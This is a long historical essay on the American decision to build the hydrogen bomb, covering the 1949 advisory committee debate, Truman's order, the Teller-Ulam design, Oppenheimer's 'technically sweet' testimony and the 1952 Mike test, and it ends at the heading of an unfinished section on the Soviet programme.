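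Eight of the committee's nine members met in Washington from 28 to 30 October. The generals they questioned had not worked out what they would do with such a bomb, and Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought its main value would be psychological. Conant was flatly opposed. Hartley Rowe, an engineer who had worked at Los Alamos, agreed with him, saying, "We built one Frankenstein." According to Lilienthal's diary, on the Saturday Fermi thought that one "must explore it and do it", and that this would leave open whether to use it. Rabi, another physicist on the committee, expected the government to go ahead whatever the committee advised.

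By Sunday all eight opposed the crash programme, and Fermi had signed a statement calling the weapon evil. Lilienthal thought the committee might well have favoured the Super without Conant, and Oppenheimer later said that Conant's firmness was one reason he had changed his own mind. Nobody had learned any new physics over the weekend. Fermi had arrived believing that exploration came first and moral questions later, and a day of argument changed his mind.

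The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought that "an imaginative and concerted attack" had a better than even chance of producing the hydrogen bomb within five years, but its members all agreed that an all-out effort would be wrong at that moment. They all hoped that nobody would develop the weapon, but they disagreed about how firmly the United States should commit itself to not developing it.

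Six members (Conant, Oppenheimer, DuBridge, Rowe, the metallurgist Cyril Smith and Oliver Buckley of Bell Laboratories) wanted an unqualified refusal to build the bomb. "We believe a super bomb should never be produced," they wrote. They argued that using it would mean deciding to slaughter a vast number of civilians, and that it might become a weapon of genocide because its power had no inherent limit. They did not think an American hydrogen bomb would deter the Soviets from building their own. If the Soviets did attack with one, America's stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective for reprisals as a hydrogen bomb. They argued that the United States could set an example of some limit on total war by refusing to build it.

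Fermi and Rabi condemned the weapon just as severely, but they made the refusal to build it depend on what other countries did. They wanted the President to say that starting such a programme was wrong on fundamental ethical principles, and to invite other nations to join a pledge against it. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because a country that broke it would have to test its bomb, and American instruments would very probably detect the test.

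Galison and Bernstein find both positions incomplete. Fermi and Rabi's conditional refusal implied that America would need the bomb if the Soviets built one, but they did not explain why, even though they also said atomic bombs were enough for retaliation. None of the eight explained why they now wanted to renounce the Super after supporting slow research on it since 1947. The most likely explanation is that they could avoid the question while research was slow, but not once a crash programme was proposed.

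### Knowledge that required the weapon

The committee's report bears directly on curiosity about whether the Super would work. Its members saw "no experimental approach short of actual test" that would add substantially to their confidence in a design. More theory would help but could not settle the matter, because the conditions inside the device would be so unfamiliar. Finding a workable model, or establishing that there was none, might take many tests. The members wanted the government to tell the public that the weapon could not "be explored without developing it and proof-firing it".

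Bradbury had made much the same point in 1945 to argue for eventually finding out, but here it supported a refusal. Physicists could measure in a laboratory how readily tritium fused without endangering anyone, but they could learn whether the Super worked only by having one built and exploded. Fermi and Rabi's pledge also relied on this need for a test, since a country that could confirm by calculation that its weapon would work could have cheated in secret.

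The other claim was that the knowledge was dangerous. Fermi and Rabi wrote that because the weapon's destructiveness had no limit, "its very existence and the knowledge of its construction" endangered humanity as a whole. The majority thought it would be much better for mankind if nobody showed that such a weapon could work until world opinion changed. It was unusual for eminent scientists to object in writing to finding out whether a weapon could work, as well as to stockpiling it. They did not explain how the finding would do harm, but a successful test would show every other government that the effort was worth making. In December Manley added, with the majority's endorsement, that American work would inevitably help the Soviets develop the weapon.

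The committee did not try to keep the basic idea secret. It asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement, and the Commission told Truman that the Russians already knew the principles. Neither of the two statements attached to the report called for an end to calculation. The members wanted a working design, and the proof that it worked, to remain undiscovered.

### How much more destructive the bomb would be

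The majority described a weapon with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb and 20 to 100 times the area of damage. The second range is so much smaller because a blast spreads out in three dimensions. The distance at which it can still wreck a building grows roughly as the cube root of the energy, and the area inside that distance grows as the square of the distance, so

damaged area ∝ (energy)^(2/3).

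For 100 times the energy this gives 100^(2/3), or about 21.5 times the area. For 1,000 times the energy it gives exactly 100 times.

Opponents and supporters of the hydrogen bomb evidently agreed on how large an area it would destroy. Fermi and Rabi, who opposed it, estimated that it would destroy 150 to about 1,000 square miles. The upper figure is the area of a circle nearly 18 miles in radius. Dividing their figures by the majority's multiples of 20 and 100 gives 7.5 to 10 square miles for an ordinary atomic bomb. McMahon, who wanted the hydrogen bomb built, calculated that 143 atomic bombs would destroy the same 1,000 square miles, or about 7 square miles each.

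Large bombs waste energy. If the energy of a bomb 1,000 times as powerful as an atomic bomb were divided among 1,000 atomic bombs, they would destroy ten times the area. In December DuBridge calculated that each Super would use the fissionable material of four atomic bombs, and that producing its tritium would take enough reactor time to make four more, so the country would give up eight atomic bombs for each Super. He thought thirty atomic bombs could do the same job against any realistic target. After allowing for other costs, he estimated that a Super was only two to three times cheaper for the area it destroyed. He conceded that sending one bomb was easier than sending thirty, but said the bombers would need about the same escort.

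These calculations weakened the military case for the Super, but McMahon also drew his best argument from them. He asked Truman what moral line separated 1,000 square miles scorched by one bomb from 1,000 square miles scorched by 143. DuBridge did not claim to have found one, but he asked why the country should make its moral position worse if it was already bad. The committee's point about limits was a better answer. A ship or submarine could carry a Super of any size, so the comparison with 143 atomic bombs held only for a Super that an aircraft could lift.

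### The weapons the committee supported

The same report recommended much other weapons work. The members wanted high-priority studies of how to produce more material for atomic bombs. They asked for more effort on battlefield atomic weapons, and they strongly favoured the booster if tests planned for 1951 went well. They also wanted a new source of neutrons, which could be used to make tritium and agents for radiological warfare. The majority told the Commission that they did not intend the neutron-producing reactors as a step towards the Super.

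The committee's approval of the booster, which used a small charge of fusion fuel, fits awkwardly with its opposition to the Super. Oppenheimer had urged faster work on the booster in 1948 partly because it would test the fuels a Super would need. Building the booster would therefore answer some of the physicists' questions about fusion, though the rest would remain open without the Super. The committee's members were cautious about the Super but remained willing to explore other weapons.

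Some of the opposition was also about strategy. Conant wanted the United States to defend Europe with ground forces and tactical atomic bombs, and feared that the Super would look like a cheap substitute. *Super Bomb* (Young and Schilling, 2019), a history that draws on interviews with more than sixty people involved, describes the struggle as in many ways a proxy battle over strategic bombing and the air force command responsible for it. The committee's caution and Teller's curiosity therefore don't fully explain the dispute.

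### Teller's duty to explore

Teller answered the objectors in a March 1950 article, "Back to the Laboratories". He wrote that scientists are not responsible for the laws of nature, and that their job is to find out how those laws operate and how they can serve the human will. The American people and their elected representatives, he argued, should decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb, and whether and how to use it. He went further in a 1955 article on the bomb's history. "It is our specific duty as scientists to explore and to explain," he wrote, and to shy away from "exploring the limits of human achievement" would be unfaithful to Western civilisation. He thought that beyond this duty, scientists had only the responsibilities of any other citizen. He was confident that people would be good and wise enough to control whatever scientists discovered.

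This argument is more serious than its critics sometimes allow, because scientists who refuse to explore a weapon are also making a decision for everyone else, without having been elected to do so. But it requires a clear line between exploring a weapon and building it, and the committee had found that only a full test could show whether the Super worked. If so, scientists would have had to build one to finish exploring it, and the public could then have decided only whether to make more.

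The public was in no position to choose. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to two presidents, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the debate had been secret until late on, with only a few participants. Teller did not keep to his own division of labour either. He had pressed his colleagues to develop the bomb and had helped persuade members of the Joint Committee. According to Time's *The Work of Many Men*, he said in 1955 that great gratitude was due to the men who had "arrived at the correct conclusions" after the Soviet test.

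Teller's reasons had also changed. In July 1945 he told Szilard that he worked because the problems interested him. In 1950 he was appealing to duty, partly because his colleagues were more interested in other work. "Our scientific community has been out on a honeymoon with mesons," he complained, referring to newly discovered particles that many physicists were studying. "The holiday is over." Rabi had made a similar remark the previous October, when (as Alvarez remembered it) he told Alvarez and Lawrence that they had been playing with their cyclotron for four years and it was time they got back to work. Curiosity kept Teller working on the Super, but it did little to help him recruit others, because many physicists found the most interesting problems of 1950 outside weapons research.

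Einstein and Weisskopf rejected Teller's division of labour. They thought that scientists' knowledge obliged them to oppose such weapons. On a television programme on 12 February 1950, Einstein spoke of the "apparently inexorable character" of the arms race, in which each step seemed to follow inevitably from the one before. He blamed this on governments seeking security through national armaments, and wanted a supranational authority instead. He had little faith in a ban on any single weapon, so the committee's remedy appealed to him no more than Teller's did.

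Weisskopf's influence was more direct. In the autumn of 1949 Teller had asked Bethe to join the project. Bethe and Weisskopf talked it over and agreed that even if America won a war fought with hydrogen bombs, the world afterwards would not be the one they wanted to preserve, and Bethe decided not to join. In February 1950 Bethe and Weisskopf were among twelve physicists who called for a pledge that America would never use the bomb first. In *The Hydrogen Bomb*, an article that Galison and Bernstein quote, Bethe (1950) wrote that "we would lose far more than our lives" in a hydrogen-bomb war, because liberty and human values would be lost too.

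Teller gave the same practical reply he had given Fermi in 1945, that refusing to build the bomb would only delay it. Whether he was right depended mostly on what the Soviet Union did, which neither side of the American debate knew. If he was right, his reply supported building the bomb to keep up with a rival, and a duty to explore for its own sake did not strengthen that argument.

### The pressure on Truman

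The Atomic Energy Commission split over the committee's advice on 9 November. Lilienthal and two others opposed developing the Super, while Strauss and Gordon Dean favoured it if talks with Moscow failed. Lilienthal (1949) sent Truman their views in a memorandum, *Development of a "Super" Bomb*. The commissioners warned him that several scientists had become "missionaries for the project" and that the Joint Committee was preparing to act. They also thought an all-out programme would need scientists' support, and doubted it would get that support unless the scientists' leaders understood and backed the policy. Henry Smyth, the only physicist among the five, argued that the President could reverse a refusal more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Dean answered that a public renunciation would hand the Soviet Union a potential monopoly.

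McMahon wrote to Truman on 21 November that "disarmament by example" resembled appeasement. Two days later, the Joint Chiefs said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb and the United States not to. Strauss told the President that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give up the bomb on moral grounds, and that America must be as completely armed as any possible enemy.

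None of this amounted to a plan for using the weapon. Robert LeBaron, who headed the Pentagon's liaison committee with the Commission, admitted to Manley that military analysts had not yet thought deeply about how to use it, but said that the existence of a weapon always brought out new ideas for using it. The services asked for a Super only after scientists had told them it might be possible and the Soviet test had frightened them. This fits the modest claim that scientists, out of curiosity, keep an option available until a sponsor wants it.

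Truman tried to keep the argument private. After a senator let the secret slip on television and the Washington Post reported it on its front page, Truman barred government employees and scientific advisers from discussing it publicly. He then asked three men for a recommendation: Lilienthal, who opposed the bomb; Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, who wanted it; and Acheson. The outcome depended on Acheson, whom Truman trusted.

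Oppenheimer's argument baffled Acheson, who asked an associate, "How can you persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'?" Acheson believed that military strength made diplomacy more effective. Critics were also already accusing him of having "lost" China, and he may not have wanted them to accuse him of leaving America weak. Within the State Department, George Kennan argued against the bomb and Paul Nitze for it. Oppenheimer seems to have understood after talking to Acheson that he had lost, and he dropped his plan to appeal to the President directly.

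On 19 January 1950 Truman said that a new paper from the Joint Chiefs "made a lot of sense", in effect telling Acheson's side that it had won the argument. The three advisers brought him their recommendation on 31 January, which Lilienthal had signed reluctantly. The meeting lasted seven minutes. According to Coffey's *Building the hydrogen bomb* (2013), Truman asked, "What the hell are we waiting for?" Many members of the House of Representatives cheered the announcement, and a poll found 73 per cent in favour and 18 per cent against.

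Coffey thinks Truman simply needed to look tough. Galison and Bernstein give more weight to his own inclinations and his respect for Acheson, but they also consider the outcome virtually inevitable by then. They conclude more broadly that scientists supplied the idea, but that Truman and Acheson made the decision and probably were not swayed by the scientists' arguments. That last point is well supported for the bomb's opponents, since all eight advisers at the October meeting had argued against the crash programme and failed. It is a little too strong for the advocates, because McMahon's warnings about a Soviet lead closely followed what Lawrence, Alvarez and Teller had been saying. These scientists had therefore helped to supply the fear of a Soviet lead as well as the idea for the bomb.

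### What Truman decided, and what he left open

Truman announced that he had told the Commission to continue work on "all forms of atomic weapons, including the so-called hydrogen or super bomb". Lilienthal had suggested the word "continue" to make clear that the Commission was not starting from nothing, but the word also made the decision sound smaller than it was.

The political scientist Warner Schilling argued in a 1961 article, subtitled "How to Decide Without Actually Choosing", that Truman made a decision without settling the main choice, which was whether the United States should produce hydrogen bombs and rely on them. The documents largely support him. Truman's advisers had recommended going at least as far as a test. Acheson had wanted them to say explicitly that the President was deferring any decision on production, but gave way when Johnson objected. Truman also ordered a review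 of national strategy, which became the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. The review's terms of reference raised the question of whether a programme "directed toward determining feasibility prejudges the more fundamental decisions".

If the committee was right that only a full test could determine feasibility, then a programme to determine it was probably a programme to build and explode a hydrogen bomb. Truman had also ordered more than an experiment. According to Foster's later Pentagon memorandum, *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, the President left the scale and pace of the work to the Commission and the Defense Department, but directed them to develop the means of carrying the bomb at the same time. Still, it is easier to approve finding out whether something is possible than to approve a weapon that one's own advisers have called genocidal, so the language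 of inquiry was useful to politicians who may have had no curiosity about fusion.

The decision did not stay open for long. Fuchs had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union, and he had attended the 1946 conference on the Super. Coffey writes that Truman knew this before the meeting of 31 January. Galison and Bernstein date the news to the following day and find no evidence from the time that it came earlier, so the case probably did not affect the decision itself, though it strongly affected what followed. Oppenheimer told officials that if the Soviets had made any progress with what Fuchs gave them, "they were marvelous indeed", because there had been so little to give. Others in Washington assumed the worst. By March, 68 per cent of Americans in another poll wanted to seek international control before going ahead with the bomb. On 10 March Truman secretly ordered preparations for producing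 it, without waiting to learn whether it could be made to work.

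## The 1951 design and the scientists who changed their minds

When Truman told the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on the hydrogen bomb, nobody knew how to make one. Bethe, in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, recalled that in January 1950 there was "really no clear technical program", and that new calculations at Los Alamos soon showed how weak the grounds for optimism had been. The laboratory was still relying largely on its beliefs from 1946. *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* (Bethe, 1952) lists those beliefs, only the first of which survived 1950: that a rich mixture of tritium and deuterium would burn if it got hot enough, that the burning would probably then spread through pure liquid deuterium and keep itself going, and that the tritium to start it would be affordable.

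### The calculations of 1950

Ulam checked how much tritium it would take to ignite the deuterium. He had one assistant and worked apart from the main theoretical effort, which followed Teller's ideas. He found that it would take far more than Teller had told the General Advisory Committee that spring. Other theorists at the laboratory did more thorough calculations and agreed with him.

Making tritium reduced the amount of plutonium the country could produce. A reactor that makes an atom of tritium uses up a neutron that could have made an atom of plutonium, which is about 80 times as heavy, so each gram of tritium meant about 80 fewer grams of plutonium. In December 1949 DuBridge had assumed that producing the tritium for one Super would mean giving up four atomic bombs. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the Joint Committee that the country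 might have to give up 100 or 150 ordinary bombs to get one hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee had expected a Super to damage at most 100 times the area that an atomic bomb would, so by Dean's estimate it would damage no more area than the bombs given up for it, and possibly a third less.

In the summer of 1950 Fermi and Ulam examined whether the deuterium would keep burning. The burning part has to heat the fuel next to it before too much energy escapes. Their approximate calculation suggested that it would not, so the reaction would die out. In 1951 new measurements showed that deuterium nuclei fuse less readily than physicists had thought, which made sustained burning look even less likely. Bethe noted that only a full machine calculation could settle the matter, though he expected the Super to be impractical even if it worked. He concluded that every important point of the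 1946 programme had been wrong. This was a little harsh, since by his own account nobody had seriously doubted that the mixture would burn.

Ulam remembered that the bad news once drove Teller to tears of frustration. Von Neumann never lost heart. Oppenheimer, Ulam thought, "seemed rather glad to learn of the difficulties". When the General Advisory Committee met that autumn, Teller argued that better data might improve the bomb's prospects, and Fermi replied that better data would probably only confirm how poor those prospects were. According to the Commission's official history, which Galison and Bernstein quote, Teller "could offer little more than determination". Around the turn of the year, a panel under Oppenheimer advised that the hydrogen bomb was a long-range project, unlikely to succeed within five years, and that Los Alamos should concentrate on smaller and more efficient atomic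 bombs.

Physicists had used pencils and calculating machines to largely answer the question of whether the Super design would work, at no risk to anyone. If that had been all they wanted to know, they could have stopped. Bethe thought the results of 1950 would have led nearly every scientist to give up on the hydrogen bomb. The work went on because the President had ordered it, because the laboratory had already planned a fusion experiment in the Pacific for the spring of 1951, and because Teller would not accept the answer.

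### Ulam's defence of calculating

Ulam had no moral doubts about his work on the hydrogen bomb. "I did not feel it was immoral to try to calculate physical phenomena," he wrote in his 1976 memoirs. He thought that whether the bomb was worth having was a grave political question that had little to do with the physics. He also thought that using calculus to design terrible things didn't make calculus itself bad.

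He also believed that nobody should start a project that might lead to something horrible. But once such possibilities exist, he asked, "is it not better to examine whether or not they are real?" He thought it conceited to assume that something could not be done without him, and he felt safer with the matter in the hands of scientists than in those of demagogues or well-meaning politicians who did not understand it. He added that the Russians would build hydrogen bombs anyway, that the damage would not differ essentially from what atomic bombs could do, and that such destructive weapons might make war less likely.

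For most of 1950, Ulam's own work was a good argument for this position, since examining the Super had shown that the danger was probably not real. But once the Super had failed, there was no existing possibility left to examine, and looking for a different design was much closer to starting a project. Ulam's rule has no defined boundary between examining and starting, and within months he had helped to make the hydrogen bomb possible.

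### Radiation implosion

In December 1950 Ulam suggested using the energy of one atomic bomb to compress material. According to Bethe, he was looking for a way to use scarce uranium and plutonium more economically and was not thinking about fusion. Early in 1951 he took the idea to Teller, who had begun to see the advantages of compressing fusion fuel. Teller combined Ulam's idea with his own work, and on 9 March they issued a secret joint report.

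In the Super, the atomic bomb was meant to make the fuel extremely hot. Teller and Ulam proposed using it to make the fuel extremely dense, because denser fuel burns more easily, and Teller saw that the bomb's X-ray radiation could compress it. Bethe later described this as two separate discoveries, that high density would help and that radiation could produce it. By 4 April Teller had a new type of hydrogen bomb on paper. In Galison and Bernstein's account, a weapon that had looked ruinously expensive and perhaps impossible became, in theory, practical and comparatively cheap.

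The Pacific experiment, code-named George, confirmed in May that an atomic bomb could ignite deuterium and tritium. Lawrence had bet a worried Teller five dollars that it would, and Teller was delighted to pay. George provided no decisive evidence about the Super, as the General Advisory Committee had pointed out in advance, but by then that hardly mattered.

On 16 June Oppenheimer opened a three-day meeting in Princeton to review the programme. All five commissioners attended, as did five members of the General Advisory Committee and Bethe, Fermi, Bradbury and Teller. Teller was not listed as a speaker, but he insisted on presenting the new design, furious that it might not get the attention it deserved. He later testified that Oppenheimer "warmly supported this new approach". Bethe recalled that everyone there favoured pursuing it quickly and preparing a test as soon as it was clear what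 to test. The General Advisory Committee was more guarded in writing that October, calling the design "a certainly interesting, possibly encouraging line of attack".

The new design did not answer the moral objection of 1949. The committee had feared a weapon of unlimited power, and the design made such a weapon look cheap as well. Anyone who had opposed the Super only because of what it could do to civilians should have been more worried after March 1951.

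### "Technically sweet"

Oppenheimer explained himself under oath at the Commission's hearing on his loyalty, which opened in April 1954. William Borden, a former aide to Senator McMahon, had accused him in November 1953 of being a Soviet spy, partly because Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb. Officials promised the witnesses confidentiality but published the transcript that year with cuts. The government has since released the full text, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full* reports. The restored passages add technical detail to his account of the bomb but do not change its meaning.

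On 13 April, giving his own account, Oppenheimer said that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and that people argue about what to do with it only after they have had their technical success. He said this was how it had been with the atomic bomb. He also said he could hardly imagine the 1949 report having the same tone if the committee had known then what it learned by early 1951. Oppenheimer was explaining why his advice had changed, but people usually quote the "technically sweet" remark as a general confession about scientists. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton later borrowed it to explain his own career.

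Three days later, a questioner asked whether his concern had grown as the bomb became more practicable. Oppenheimer answered that his feeling about developing the bomb, as distinct from using it, had moved the opposite way. He called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing" that made little technical sense, so one could argue that the country should not want the bomb even if it could have it. The 1951 programme, he said, was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". This left the military, political and humane problem of what to do with the bomb once the country had it.

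### Whether the design changed his mind

Taken at face value, Oppenheimer's sworn testimony in 1954 is the best evidence in this history that an elegant solution overcame a moral objection. The timing supports it. He was still playing down the hydrogen bomb in the winter of 1950–51, but by June he was backing it. The design was new that spring, while the Soviet Union had had an atomic bomb for nearly two years, the Korean War had been going on for a year, and China had entered that war the previous November. The evidence that Oppenheimer did change his mind in 1951, and did not simply say so in 1954, comes from Teller, who testified against him.

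But the discovery that made the bomb elegant also made it feasible, and that alone might have been enough to change the scientists' minds. In 1949 the committee had hoped that nobody would ever show that such a weapon could work. Once American physicists had a promising design, they had to consider that Soviet physicists might find one too, which made refusing to build the bomb much riskier. This argument didn't depend on the design being elegant. Yet Oppenheimer explained his change of mind by the quality of the programme, even though he had the chance to talk about the Soviets instead.

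Oppenheimer also had reasons to describe his objection as technical. His accusers said he had gone on obstructing the bomb after the President ordered it. A moral objection might well have outlasted the order, but a technical one would have ended once the problem was solved. Time's *National Affairs* printed the cross-examination, in which the board's lawyer, Roger Robb, read out the majority's sentence that a super bomb should never be produced and asked whether this opposed only a crash programme. "No," Oppenheimer said. "It opposed the program." On the same day that he called the 1951 programme sweet, he also said something useful for a man suspected of obstruction, that during the war he would have done anything he was asked to do if he had thought it technically feasible.

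Oppenheimer had raised his technical doubts about the Super with Conant in October 1949, so he did not invent them for the hearing. But his apparent pleasure at the bad news of 1950 suggests that they were never his only doubts. In February 1951, Lewis Strauss complained that men who had once cited moral reasons against the Super were now latching on to scientific ones. He thought the technical objections were cover for the moral ones. At the hearing, Oppenheimer came close to presenting the moral objection as a by-product of the technical one. Probably neither account is right, and each kind of doubt had made the other easier to hold.

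### Bethe, Fermi and Feynman

Bethe's change of mind is better documented and had less to do with the design. He had been interested enough in the hydrogen bomb to take out a patent on it in 1949. In February 1950 he told Bradbury that developing it was morally wrong and unwise, and that he would take no part in discussions of it, but that his decision might change if war broke out. After war broke out in Korea that June, Bethe reluctantly agreed to consult on the project, still hoping that the bomb would prove impossible. This was months before the 1951 design, and he was acting on a condition he had stated in advance.

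Bethe became more committed to the hydrogen bomb after the work of Teller and Ulam. Galison and Bernstein attribute this to his belief that a feasible bomb meant a race, which the United States had to win. That belief is in some tension with his memorandum of May 1952, in which he wrote that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviet project had taken a similar course. He may have thought a Soviet success unlikely but too dangerous to ignore. He may also have enjoyed the problem more than he said. The documents don't establish his motive, but fear of a rival is enough to explain what he did.

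Technical appeal explains Fermi's case even less well. In October 1949 he had signed a statement calling the weapon evil, and he began working on it after Truman's decision, when the Super was going badly. His main contribution in 1950 was to help show that the Super would probably fail. Fermi may have felt bound by the President's decision, or he may have wanted to know the answer. Galison and Bernstein do not explain why he joined the work. Rabi, who had signed the same statement, also consulted for the project later.

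John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist, had not opposed the hydrogen bomb, but he did not want to interrupt his research in Europe to join the project. While staying with the physicist Niels Bohr in Copenhagen, he mentioned his hesitation at breakfast. Bohr asked whether he imagined that Europe would be free of Soviet control without the atomic bomb, and Wheeler left for Los Alamos. By early 1951 he was setting up a second group of theorists at Princeton, because too few were willing to move to New Mexico.

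On 29 March Wheeler tried to recruit his former student Richard Feynman, one of the most gifted theorists of the wartime laboratory. Wheeler put the chance of war by September at 40 per cent or more. He mocked what he called the "hair-shirt philosophy" of many nuclear physicists, who thought that because nuclear physics was interesting they must not work on it in wartime, and should advise generals on tactics instead. He said Feynman would make more difference at Princeton than anywhere else in the country, but Feynman declined.

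Wheeler wrote to Feynman twenty days after Teller and Ulam's report, but the parts of his letter that Galison and Bernstein print do not describe the new idea. Feynman may therefore have turned down the bomb without seeing what was technically sweet about it. He was also planning a year in Brazil, and Bradbury had listed him as "pretty definitely 'no'" a year earlier. Still, his refusal shows that a hard problem, a persuasive friend and a fair chance of war were not enough to persuade everyone. Bradbury had met the same reluctance in March 1950. He thought the best way to attract theorists would be to tell them how much of the problem remained unsolved, but secrecy prevented this.

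Galison and Bernstein think the new design was the real turning point for most of the scientists, and that some found it attractive for purely technical reasons. The first point is persuasive, since open opposition faded once the bomb looked certain to work. They cite only Oppenheimer for the second. He is the only one of the best-known objectors whose change of mind clearly followed a technical discovery more closely than a war or a presidential order. His evidence comes from a hearing at which his career was at stake.

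### Whether someone was bound to find the design

Bethe and Teller disagreed about how the design came about, which matters for any claim that the bomb was inevitable. If the idea was a lucky inspiration, a country that held back might have delayed the hydrogen bomb for a long time, but if it was the natural next step, any laboratory that worked hard enough would have found it.

Bethe traced the design to three accidents. Los Alamos had considered several ways of igniting the fuel in the George experiment, and happened to choose one in which radiation would also compress it. This led theorists to study fusion at high density, and after some months Teller made a bold extrapolation that few others would have tried. Ulam then made his suggestion about atomic bombs at just the right time. Bethe wrote that none of these was an obvious step that every thorough investigation would have taken, and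 that more work would probably not have brought them sooner.

Teller believed that more effort could have produced the idea in 1946 or 1947. At the 1954 hearing he said that if Oppenheimer had merely given the work his moral support in 1945, many scientists would have stayed at Los Alamos and the country would have had the bomb "just about 4 years earlier". When Teller drafted a conciliatory history of the project that autumn, the physicist James Franck warned him that presenting the design as a natural consequence of earlier ideas might look like a hidden attack on Oppenheimer. Two weeks later Bethe wrote to Teller that he would publish his own history, which would be hard on Teller, unless Teller cleared the laboratory of causing delays.

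Bethe's *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, which he wrote in 1954 "in some anger" and published only in 1982, gives a different reason for the scientists' exodus of 1946. Bethe writes that the scientists, like the soldiers, felt they had done their duty and wanted to return to teaching and pure research, where they could exchange ideas freely. If so, curiosity about other subjects might have drawn Oppenheimer's colleagues away even if he had given his moral support.

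Bethe's account of the steps is detailed and plausible, but it proves less than he wanted. A laboratory that tries several approaches is more likely to have a lucky accident. The idea appeared little more than thirteen months after Truman's order, which Bethe himself found remarkably soon. That is roughly what one would expect if a large effort had made the discovery likely. Teller's dates are also doubtful. Bethe pointed out that the laboratory could develop the design quickly only because it had fast computers that had not existed a year earlier and understood atomic bombs much better than it had in 1946. Someone might have had the idea in 1946 and been unable to do much with it.

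Oppenheimer's testimony was closer to Bethe's view. He said that the ideas of 1951 were inventions rather than discoveries, that he could not explain why nobody had thought of them earlier, and that "invention is a somewhat erratic thing". The rate at which deuterium fuses is a fact of nature that anyone can discover by measuring it carefully, but a way of making a bomb is an invention that people may not think of.

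According to Bethe's memorandum, Ulam's contribution came from efforts to improve atomic bombs. The General Advisory Committee had encouraged that work in the same report that opposed the Super, so renouncing the hydrogen bomb would not have stopped it, and the United States might still have come upon the idea. But nobody might have been trying to ignite fusion fuel when Ulam made his suggestion, and it might have remained a way of saving plutonium. The timing therefore seems to have depended a good deal on Teller, although somebody, somewhere, would probably have found the design eventually.

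### The attempt to postpone the first test

In April 1952 Acheson set up a panel to advise the State Department on disarmament. Oppenheimer chaired it, and its members included Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency. Acheson had not expected the panel to interfere with the hydrogen bomb. But in May the members agreed to propose postponing the bomb's first full-scale test, planned for that autumn, and seeking an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither country would carry out such tests.

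Like Fermi and Rabi in 1949, they relied on the fact that a hydrogen bomb needed a test, which the other side could detect without inspectors. The Soviets would learn from a successful American test that the bomb was possible, and would have an urgent reason to match it. They might even find clues to the design in the debris. The panel also thought that the United States and its allies had more cities that were suitable targets for hydrogen bombs than the Soviet bloc did, and that the American lead in atomic bombs was large enough to make waiting safe. Bush told Acheson it would be wrong to carry out the test days before a presidential election and leave the next administration in a more dangerous world it had no part in choosing.

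Paul Nitze, who had argued for the bomb in 1949, made the case against delay to Acheson. He said the Soviets could use a ban to catch up in the laboratory and then break it, that distant monitoring might not always work, and that the Soviets would never accept inspectors. He also hoped an American lead would frighten them into an agreement. Nobody could prove either side right without trying the ban, but the panel had almost no allies left in Washington. Truman did not reappoint Oppenheimer, Conant or DuBridge to the General Advisory Committee when their terms ended that summer, after several scientists had campaigned against Oppenheimer. Conant wrote in his diary that he was leaving "a bad business now threatening to become really bad".

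In October Acheson and the Secretary of Defense, Robert Lovett, quickly dismissed the proposal at a meeting of the National Security Council, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers about it. Truman never saw the panel's request. He wanted a short delay to keep the test out of the election campaign, but according to Galison and Bernstein, the Commission's advisers thought even a brief postponement would waste too much.

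The panel's proposal is the best reason not to take the "technically sweet" testimony too literally. Oppenheimer told the hearing that the 1951 programme had left nothing to argue about except what to do with the bomb. Yet in 1952, when the design was already available, he argued that the country should not complete it because a successful test would make the world more dangerous. The elegance of the design may have silenced his objections for a while or confined them to the question of testing, but it did not remove them.

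### The Mike test

The Commission kept to its date, though Teller had wanted to test four to six months earlier and complained that August that progress was still too slow. Bethe thought an earlier test would very probably have failed, because the designers ran into unforeseen trouble in March 1952 and needed until the last possible moment to complete a major redesign. Even in May, he thought no one could predict whether the device would work.

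The device, called Mike, was the size of a house and weighed about 80 tons, so no aircraft could have carried it. An official paper written before the test described it as a feasibility experiment, not a weapon test, and expected a yield of about 5 megatons, or 5 million tons of TNT. Kenneth Ford, who had joined the project as a graduate student in 1950, recounts in *Hydrogen Bomb Physicist's Book Runs Afoul of Energy Department* that Mike exploded at Eniwetok on 1 November 1952 with a force of about 10 megatons and destroyed the island of Elugelab. He describes the two and a half years after he joined as the time when the bomb went "from dubious to likely to certain". A few days after the test, the Commission told President-elect Dwight Eisenhower that the island was missing.

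Mike was nearly 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. By the two-thirds rule that both sides used in 1949, it could have devastated about 76 times the area.

Two weeks later the United States tested King, an atomic bomb about 40 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Some of its designers had thought of it as a substitute in case the hydrogen bomb failed. Bethe had noted in May that the yields of practical atomic and hydrogen bombs were getting closer, and that hydrogen bombs were far more complicated. King's success did not reduce enthusiasm for hydrogen bombs. Officials had expected to need about eighteen months after Mike to produce a usable weapon. In March 1954, sixteen months after Mike, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry. It was one and a half times as powerful as Mike and more than twice as powerful as its designers had predicted.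 Its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them.

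## The Soviet and British hydrogen bombs, and a larger bomb never built

Soviet physicists exploded their first bomb with fusion fuel on 12 August 1953, nine months after Mike. It had the force of about 400,000 tons of TNT, a little less than the American atomic bomb King, and most of its energy came from fission. In November 1955 they tested a different kind of bomb that used radiation implosion and reached 1.6 megatons. Advocates of the American bomb had warned in 1949 that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. The Soviet Union had no working design, but it had started its crash programme before the United States did.

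### The Soviet programme

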